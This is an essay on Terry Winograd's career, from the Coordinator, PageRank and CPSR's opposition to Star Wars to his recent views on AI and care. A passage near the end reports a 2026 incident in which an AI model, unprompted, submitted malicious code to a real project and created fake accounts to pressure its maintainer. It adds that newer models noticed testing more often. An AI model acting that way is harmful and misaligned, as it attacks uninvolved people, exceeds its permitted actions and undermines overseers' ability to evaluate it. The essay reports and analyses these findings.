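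Users of the Coordinator could send "free-form" messages, although *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work* (Dix, Finlay and colleagues, 1993), a set of teaching slides for a textbook, described it as a structured email system whose users must fit the conversation for action. Free-form messages only partly freed users from the categories, because once a "Request" label exists, a message without it looks like something other than a request.

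Mitch Kapor, the founder of Lotus Development, told strategy+business that the product was "a real eye-opener", and the magazine credits it with influencing Lotus Notes, a widely used program for shared office work. In *Email Reimagined*, Bogue recalled working for a company that used the product to communicate with Asia and Eastern Europe. Action Technologies later sold it to DaVinci, which already had a competing email product.

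### From philosophy to design

Winograd had developed a position through his work with Flores, but he still lacked a field. He told Vendelø that for about five years he had no label for what he did. He had left artificial intelligence and was writing a kind of philosophy without being a philosopher. Graduate students in computer science could not build a research programme on that, because they needed something concrete to apply the ideas to.

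Winograd came to think that he had been working on human-computer interaction all along. His language programs were meant both to model how people use language and to make computers easier to use. He had treated these as one problem, but he now saw that a computer could be easy to use without using ordinary language. He could still apply what he had learned about human cognition, now to fit computers to people rather than to make computers imitate them.

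Winograd had already worked with colleagues in several Stanford departments to create symbolic systems, an undergraduate major that combined computing with philosophy, linguistics and psychology. In 1991 he helped establish the university's programme in human-computer interaction, and he directed its Project on People, Computers and Design. He told strategy+business that he wanted to begin at master's level because students had realised that understanding how people use computers would be valuable in their jobs. The programme always focused more on such jobs than on "the next big research thing", though he also had a few doctoral students.

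He spent 1992–93 on leave at Interval Research, a new Palo Alto laboratory financed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and consulted there until 1998. During those years he edited *Bringing Design to Software* (1996) with John Bennett, Laura De Young and Bradley Hartfield. Its chapters were by software designers, researchers and people from older design professions. The book included a manifesto in which Kapor argued that software needed designers as distinct from engineers, just as a building needs an architect as well as a construction engineer.

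Winograd thought that a software designer creates a space in which people will act, much as an architect who plans a house affects how people will live in it. He thought the designer should start from those people's concerns. He distinguished this kind of software design from planning the structure of the code, which is what many programmers mean by the term, and from making a finished program look attractive. He told strategy+business that the question for designers is "what is the world you are creating that they're then entering". For an email program, that includes what happens to an office once everyone in it can send messages to everyone else, as well as whether the program delivers every message, which an engineer can test.

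One of Winograd's aims for design was what he calls fluency. He wanted people to use computers without thinking about them, just as fluent speakers do not think about nouns and verbs and Heidegger's carpenter does not think about his hammer. He thought the best way to achieve this would differ from task to task. For example, he still preferred a keyboard for email, while touch suited other things people do on a phone.

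This aim is hard to reconcile with the Coordinator, which made people stop to consider whether they were making a request. Its makers saw the interruption as coaching that would improve how people communicated even away from the program. Either kind of tool can be worth using, but the theory in the 1986 book does not explain when a designer should make people notice what they are doing and when to leave them alone.

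### Larry Page and Google

Winograd's best-known student was Larry Page, who founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998. Page's parents both worked in computer science, and he first met Winograd at the age of seven. At the Stanford programme's twentieth anniversary, Page said that when he was choosing where to do his doctorate, there was "basically nobody else in the world" he wanted to work with.

According to strategy+business, Page brought Winograd at least ten ideas for a dissertation, among them self-driving cars and telepresence, which were beyond a graduate student's means. The accounts of what happened next differ in an important way:

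- Page said that he woke up one day and decided that it would be easy to download the entire web and keep only the links. Winograd told him, "Yeah, that's a good one, go and do that." Page added that he was "very indebted to him".
- Winograd remembers being less enthusiastic. He thought it was not a very good dissertation project and told Page, "Give it a try. I don't see how you'll turn this into a dissertation."
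- The journalist Lawrence Fisher, who wrote the article, described the advice as Winograd's "suggestion that he work on Web search". He connected it with a *Fortune* cover on which Page appeared with the caption "The Best Advice I Ever Got".

Page and Winograd both describe the idea as Page's, and say Winograd let him pursue it, though Fisher's wording suggests that it came from Winograd. They differ only about how much Winograd liked it. Each was being generous to the other, as Page was speaking at a celebration of Winograd's programme and Winograd tends to play down his own part. Winograd was right about the dissertation, which Page never finished.

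The work grew out of the Stanford Digital Libraries project, of which Winograd was a principal investigator. The National Science Foundation and other federal agencies had funded it since 1994 to study how people could search many online collections together. Its best-known result was PageRank, a way of ranking web pages by the links between them. A page passes on its own rank in equal shares to the pages it links to, and each page's rank is the sum of the shares it receives:

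rank of a page = sum, over every page that links to it, of (that page's rank ÷ number of links on that page)

Suppose there are three pages, where A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. If the ranks add up to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but PageRank ranks A twice as high because C passes all of its rank to A, while A passes only half of its rank to B. The full method also assumes that a reader sometimes jumps to a page without following a link, so that rank does not become trapped in a group of pages that link only to each other.

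strategy+business places Winograd third among the authors of the paper that described the method, but Winograd's CV lists him fourth, after Page, Brin and Rajeev Motwani. He does not claim the central idea. He said that Page and Brin were "academic kids", who grew up knowing how scholars judge papers by their citations and carried the principle over to the web.

Winograd was a consultant to Google from 2001 to 2012. After Page spoke at a seminar in 2000, Winograd suggested that they write a book together, and Page invited him to spend a year at the company. He went in 2002–03, but instead of writing the book he joined a small design team under Marissa Mayer. One of his projects was Caribou, which became Gmail. He also advised the associate product managers, a group of new recruits. Half of his pay came in company shares. He thinks his outlook is most visible in Google's products through the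 hundreds of his former students who went to work there, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Other students and the d.school

Reid Hoffman was the eighth student to enrol in symbolic systems. He told strategy+business that Winograd was "probably directly responsible" for his going to Oxford to study philosophy, because Hoffman had become convinced that nobody understood what thought and language were. He also credited Winograd's questions with preparing him for his first real job, in user experience at Apple. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, and Sean White, who later led technology strategy at Mozilla, were also Winograd's advisees. Adam Cheyer, who developed Siri, was not listed as an advisee, but he said that Winograd's move from artificial intelligence to "augmentation", the use of computers to extend what people can do, made him think augmentation might be the right side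 to be on.

In 2005 Winograd helped found the Hasso Plattner Institute of Design at Stanford, usually called the d.school, with David Kelley of the design company IDEO and colleagues from the engineering and business schools. In its courses, students from different departments worked together on practical problems. Around 2010 Winograd and the philosopher Joshua Cohen taught one of these courses, Designing Liberation Technologies, with the University of Nairobi. Students designed mobile-phone services for people in Kenya. One project, M-Maji, was meant to help residents of Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi, find clean water for sale nearby.

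Winograd became professor emeritus in 2012 and went on advising graduate students without pay. One of them, Catalin Voss, was building software for Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, to help autistic children recognise emotions in people's faces. Venture capitalists had turned him down. Winograd put him in touch with a laboratory at Stanford's medical school, and the project had 30 devices in homes when strategy+business wrote about it. In 2019 Voss, Winograd and others published a randomised trial with 71 children. Those who used the glasses alongside their usual therapy improved more on a measure of social skills than those who had only the therapy.

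Winograd received the Computers and Thought Award of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence in 1971 for his work on SHRDLU. According to his CV, he was elected in 2004 to the CHI Academy of SIGCHI, the human-computer interaction group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and received SIGCHI's Lifetime Research Award in 2011. Other sources give a different year for his election to the academy. He is also a Fellow of the ACM, though sources give different years for this honour. His CV lists neither the ACM fellowship nor the 1971 award. Since 2022 he has been a fellow of Stanford's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence.

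## Computing and responsibility: from missile defense to language models

While Winograd was working on his book with Flores, he belonged to a group of computer scientists who feared nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the group to a mailing list that Severo Ornstein and colleagues started at PARC in 1981. Ornstein had earlier worked on military projects. People from Stanford joined, and in the summer of 1982 the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), on the model of a physicians' organisation. Winograd told Vendelø that educators, architects and psychologists had such groups too, and that any organisation with "social responsibility" in its name was then "basically trying to prevent nuclear holocaust".

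Members disagreed about which argument to make. Lucy Suchman, one of the founders, led discussions about whether to object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, preferred to argue from the limits of computers, a subject on which members could speak as experts.

### Software that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. It soon became known as "Star Wars". The defence would have to respond almost instantly, so computers would run much of it. The book chapter *Star Wars* quotes an April 1985 report in *Science* that the system might need 100 million lines of error-free code.

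CPSR argued that nobody could make such a program trustworthy. Programmers get large programs to work by using them, seeing where they fail and correcting the mistakes. The SDI software would get its first full use during a nuclear attack, when it would be too late to correct anything. Simulated attacks could test it only in situations its designers had thought of, and Soviet planners would have every reason to attack in a way the designers hadn't expected.

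The computer scientist David Parnas reached a similar conclusion from inside the programme. Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that the Defense Department had asked him in May 1985 to join an advisory panel on its computing, at $1,000 a day. He resigned, writing that the programme's goals "cannot be attained". CPSR circulated his reports, although he did not share all of its objections to the use of computers in nuclear weapons research. Later that year an assistant professor at Berkeley circulated a petition, *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, which described the programme as "technically dubious and politically unwise".

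The technical argument is strong against a shield for the whole population, since one missed warhead could destroy a city. It is weaker against a partial defence meant only to discourage an attack. It also leaves open whether a working shield would be a good thing, the question Suchman had wanted members to discuss.

Winograd wrote about a related problem in *Some Thoughts on Military Funding*, a 1984 article for CPSR's newsletter. ARPA had helped pay for the laboratory where he wrote SHRDLU. In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA planned to apply artificial intelligence to a driverless vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles around aircraft carriers. Finn and DuPont cite Winograd's writing at the time on the difficult questions this raised for CPSR members with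 anti-war roots, and on how a researcher at PARC could avoid the pressure to apply for DARPA money. Most university researchers could not, because the military was the main source of funds in their field.

Winograd was CPSR's national president from 1987 to 1990. Membership peaked in 1988–89 at 3,100 people in 21 chapters, just before the Cold War ended. At the conference in autumn 1989, he described the early work as helping to avoid "imminent military and social dangers", and asked what new threats and opportunities meant for the organisation. CPSR was also running out of money. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Mitch Kapor had just helped to found, gave it $275,000 for work on online civil liberties, and CPSR's programme moved in that direction.

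He also taught the subject. *The AI We Deserve?*, by a former teaching assistant, credits him with starting Stanford's computer science ethics courses in 1985. In 1989 he and Batya Friedman edited a collection of syllabuses on computing and social responsibility.

Winograd told Vendelø that CPSR and his departure from artificial intelligence were "really separate". CPSR was a political organisation and was never concerned with whether the theory of AI was right. His motives may well have been separate, but the arguments overlap. CPSR expected the SDI software to fail in situations its designers had not foreseen, and the 1986 book made the same criticism of symbolic AI in general.

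### A hostile reading and a comparison with bureaucracy

In January 1983, Winograd gave the French newspaper Le Monde an interview titled *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot*. John McCarthy kept an English translation on a Stanford computer, and he and others added comments to it.

Winograd said that a computer would never handle every unforeseen situation, because it lacked the "spontaneous, adaptive aptitude" of the brain. McCarthy replied that anything may look spontaneous to someone who does not understand its mechanism. He added that a programmer had to foresee situations in general terms, so that the program could react to cases nobody had foreseen in detail. Another commenter pointed out that "'never' is a very long time". When the interviewer mentioned Winograd's book with Flores, McCarthy wrote, "Oh, what fun there will be in taking this book apart!"

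Winograd also found it hard to imagine a computer with a structure open enough to produce an innovative thought. The programs that eventually did so surprised both sides. They lacked the brain's biology and relied little on programmers foreseeing situations in general terms.

His political remarks in the interview have aged better. He said that a computer network could let a novelist reach readers without a publisher's approval, and that a government censor could use the same network to inspect everything people wrote. He thought the outcome would depend on the people in charge, and he still holds that view.

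He gave a fuller account of what was wrong with symbolic AI in "Thinking machines: Can there be? Are we?", a 1987 talk that became a book chapter in 1991. Informatica published it again in *Mind <> Computer* (1995), a special issue whose editors said that Dreyfus and Winograd had been right all along.

The essay is mainly about expert systems. Their builders had given up looking for truths that were certain and were collecting thousands of small rules from specialists, hoping the rules would combine sensibly. Winograd called this "patchwork rationalism". One rule identifies a chemical spill as sulphuric acid if a sulphate test is positive. Its author may not have considered rain leaking into the building or a mislabelled bottle. A human expert would fall back on common sense, but the program can only apply its other rules.

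The terms in the rules cause trouble too. Suppose a doctor asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" Before an examination, the question is probably about that moment. If the patient has anorexia, it may be about the past day, and after surgery it may be about whether the patient is taking any food by mouth. The nurse usually knows which is meant without thinking about it. In a rule, the term "Eating" needs one fixed meaning, and the word "water" raises the same difficulty in the 1986 book's refrigerator example.

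Winograd thought that expert systems had the same strengths and weakness as bureaucracies. The sociologist Max Weber had admired bureaucracies for being fast, precise and free of personal feeling. They gain these advantages by replacing judgment with explicit rules, so they work well when cases are alike but badly when the rules do not fit a person's case.

He was more worried about responsibility. Just as a clerk can say that he is only following the rules, the user of an expert system can say, "That's what the knowledge base says." The person who wrote the rules could not foresee the case, and the person applying them does not know how the program reached its answer, so neither takes responsibility for the result. Winograd was most distressed that governments wanted such systems to control weapons.

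In *The AI We Deserve* (Morozov, Eno and colleagues, 2024), a *Boston Review* forum, the writer Evgeny Morozov praised the comparison but thought Winograd had not fully escaped the thinking he criticised. The Coordinator also existed to help organisations reach goals they had already set.

### The forecasts of 2000

When Vendelø interviewed him in February 2000, Winograd expected statistics and processing power to bring twenty more years of success. He named visual recognition as a likely example, and he was right. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics processors won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2020 networks trained on huge amounts of text were writing fluent prose.

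He was wrong about how far this would go. He thought that none of the successes would seem like a machine "thinking like a person", and that deeper progress would come from biology and "not out of more computer development". Language models came mainly from more computer development, namely larger networks, more text and faster chips. Neural networks do borrow an idea from biology, but it dates from the 1940s and 1950s, whereas Winograd had been expecting decades of new research on real brains.

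Winograd could answer that language models are still the shallow kind of success and that the deep kind has yet to arrive. That would preserve the forecast, but he would have to count much of what people once took for proof of intelligence as shallow. To his credit, he also told Vendelø that one usually doesn't see a breakthrough before it happens.

### Care

Since 2024, Winograd has returned to the subject of artificial intelligence. In October 2025 he met Suchman again at Stanford HAI's *Generative Frictions* (2025), a public conversation about CPSR and their old debate over the Coordinator. In the abstract for a February 2026 talk, he describes himself as "neither a doomer nor a booster" (Jellinek, 2026, *HCI Seminar 2/20, Terry Winograd, Stanford, What's up with AI?*).

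Winograd argues, roughly, that language models have no real understanding or intention, though they often give the illusion of both. In his view, they lack care, the human condition of having things matter to one. The good or harm they do depends on how societies choose to use them, so he concludes that people have to supply the care.

In "Machines of Caring Grace", his December 2024 reply to Morozov in *Boston Review*, Winograd quoted the philosopher John Haugeland, who put the central point more bluntly: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn."

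The idea comes from Heidegger, and in his recent slides Winograd takes much of it from the philosopher B. Scot Rousse. Rousse (2025) argues in *Care at the Edge of Automation* that caring raises questions of worth, such as which tasks are worth automating, and that these have no technical answers. A parent raising a child, for instance, is not looking for the best solution to a problem. Rousse thinks people care because they are mortal, fragile and dependent on one another.

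### Do the old arguments apply to trained networks?

In their 1986 book, Winograd and Flores objected that programmers choose in advance the objects and properties their programs will deal with. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and in the process the model acquires distinctions that no programmer chose. Winograd had allowed for something like this in 1987. He wrote that the problems he described "need not apply to a system that has developed through situated experience", although he regarded the neural networks of the time as an unproved hypothesis.

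It is debatable whether training on text counts as situated experience. A model learns from what people have written about thirst, but it has never been thirsty. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, whose essay Informatica printed just before Winograd's, suggested that a network might generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a human-like body. This claim about performance has not held up well. Models without bodies now resolve ambiguous pronouns and answer everyday questions in ways that most people find appropriate.

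Winograd took up the issue in an online session in May 2025. The announcement, SSIR's *How Do We Stay Human in the Age of AI?* (2025), acknowledges the "remarkable successes" of current systems but describes their methods as "fundamentally disconnected from human concerns and meaning". In their 1986 book, Winograd and Flores held that machines could not behave intelligently, whereas the objection now is that nothing matters to machines, however well they behave.

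Mathematics in 2026 shows why the difference matters. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though a mathematician says the company adopted his method, which it denies. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026).

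These results refute the claim that no machine can behave intelligently, unless one defines intelligence so that mathematics does not require it. They also answer Winograd's 1983 doubt about innovative thoughts. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in the rest of human life. In mathematics, a program can check whether a proof is correct, and mathematicians write down far more of their background knowledge than most people do. In "Thinking machines" Winograd quoted a colleague's remark that a brilliant chess move while the house is burning down does not show intelligence. The models that found the proofs did not have to judge whether something else mattered more, because people had already decided that the problems were worth solving.

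Whether the models understood their proofs depends on what "understand" means. If understanding a proof means being able to explain it, adapt it and notice when a similar argument fails, researchers can test for it, and a model that finds such proofs probably has a good deal of it. If understanding also requires care, no proof could count as evidence of it, and the claim that models lack understanding is nearly true by definition.

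The second view looks doubtful because a mathematician can understand a theorem without caring about it. A follower of Heidegger would fairly reply that care is a person's whole involvement in life, which she has even when a theorem bores her. But care in this sense is less directly connected to the theorem, so Winograd would still need to show why someone without it could not follow the proof.

His argument may not need the premise, though, because a machine that understood everything would still be a bad choice for deciding what is worth doing if it didn't care about anything.

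### What people let machines do

In *What's up with AI*, the slides for an October 2025 talk to the Topos Institute, Winograd (2025) complained that speculation about AI as saviour or apocalypse diverts attention from present problems. He listed inequality, loss of trust, surveillance, the replacement of human relationships, the depersonalisation of violence, the abandonment of responsibility and nihilism. He wrote on one slide that AI is not causing problems, and on the next he called it "an accelerant".

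He made the same point about work in an undated profile in The Almanac, a local newspaper. Higher productivity can improve jobs, degrade them or abolish them, and abolishing them can lead to general prosperity or to mass unemployment. In his view, the outcome depends on the political and economic system, not the technology. He added that machines take over only what people let them, because machines "don't have armies to go out and do things".

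An incident from July 2026 tests that remark. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a trial of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Without being asked, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Winograd's remark is partly right about this case, because people did let the model out. The testers had given it access to the internet and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. But allowing a machine to do one thing does not determine what else it will do in the process. The model also did not need an army, since it could act through a website and a stranger's sense of obligation. A society that wants to decide what machines take over has to be able to predict what they will do with the access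 it gives them.

Researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This fits Winograd's picture of a system that can talk about what matters without anything mattering to it. But people also do things they know are wrong, so the gap between words and conduct does not prove that nothing matters to the model.

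Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If a model can tell a test from real use, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. CPSR had a similar worry about the missile defence software, which nobody could test under real conditions.

### Alignment and judgment

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. In his slides, Winograd says it rests on a "naïve assumption" that there are general human values that someone can put into words. The trouble, in his view, is that people are tempted to state what matters once and for all and then optimise for that statement. He treats "guardrails", which rule out particular kinds of response, as a more incremental approach.

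The objection works against a designer who lists values and has a machine maximise them, but it fits current practice less well. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It names five values, and the most basic is faithfulness to human intent. Within firm limits, a model is supposed to serve the values of the people it works for, normally by following their instructions, so OpenAI does not have to state everything that matters to everyone. The company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover.

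This is close to what Winograd said in 1987 about rules and bureaucracy. The remaining disagreement is about whether a machine can have the judgment. OpenAI hopes to train it, partly by teaching models why the principles matter, but in Winograd's view, explaining why something matters does not make it matter to the listener. OpenAI's five values also include care. Rousse would object that caring is something people do and are, so adding it to a list cannot instil it. But a model might behave well in new situations without caring in his sense, and for most users that would be enough. Only the models' conduct can show whether training achieves the aim stated in the Model Spec.

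### Who supplies the care?

In The Almanac, Winograd advises against using AI where human care is what really matters. His slides include a parent's account of Grem, a talking toy that told a four-year-old it loved her. By his test, a chatbot is a poor choice where a child's affections are involved, though he regards AI as "tremendously useful" for many other things.

However, keeping a person involved does not guarantee care. Winograd's own comparison with bureaucracy shows this, since the clerk who just follows the rules is a human being. A nurse who has to approve a program's recommendations every thirty seconds may give no more care than the program does. She would need time to think about the patient and the authority to disagree, and both cost money. Winograd acknowledges that capitalism gives efficiency a very high priority, even though "sometimes being inefficient is good for things".

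He fears this could lead to a "hollowing out of humanness", in which people become like machines because they are used to dealing with them. He also fears social unrest, and thinks it very likely that the next couple of decades will bring major unrest in which computers play a part. That forecast is hard to test because it covers a long period and computers now play a part in almost everything.

The slides present regulation as one way of steering, citing laws from California and the European Union. California's SB 53 (September 2025) requires leading AI companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act bans eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The European bans fit his argument better because they restrict what people may do with the technology. The slides also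 show the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe, but they do not indicate whether Winograd agrees.
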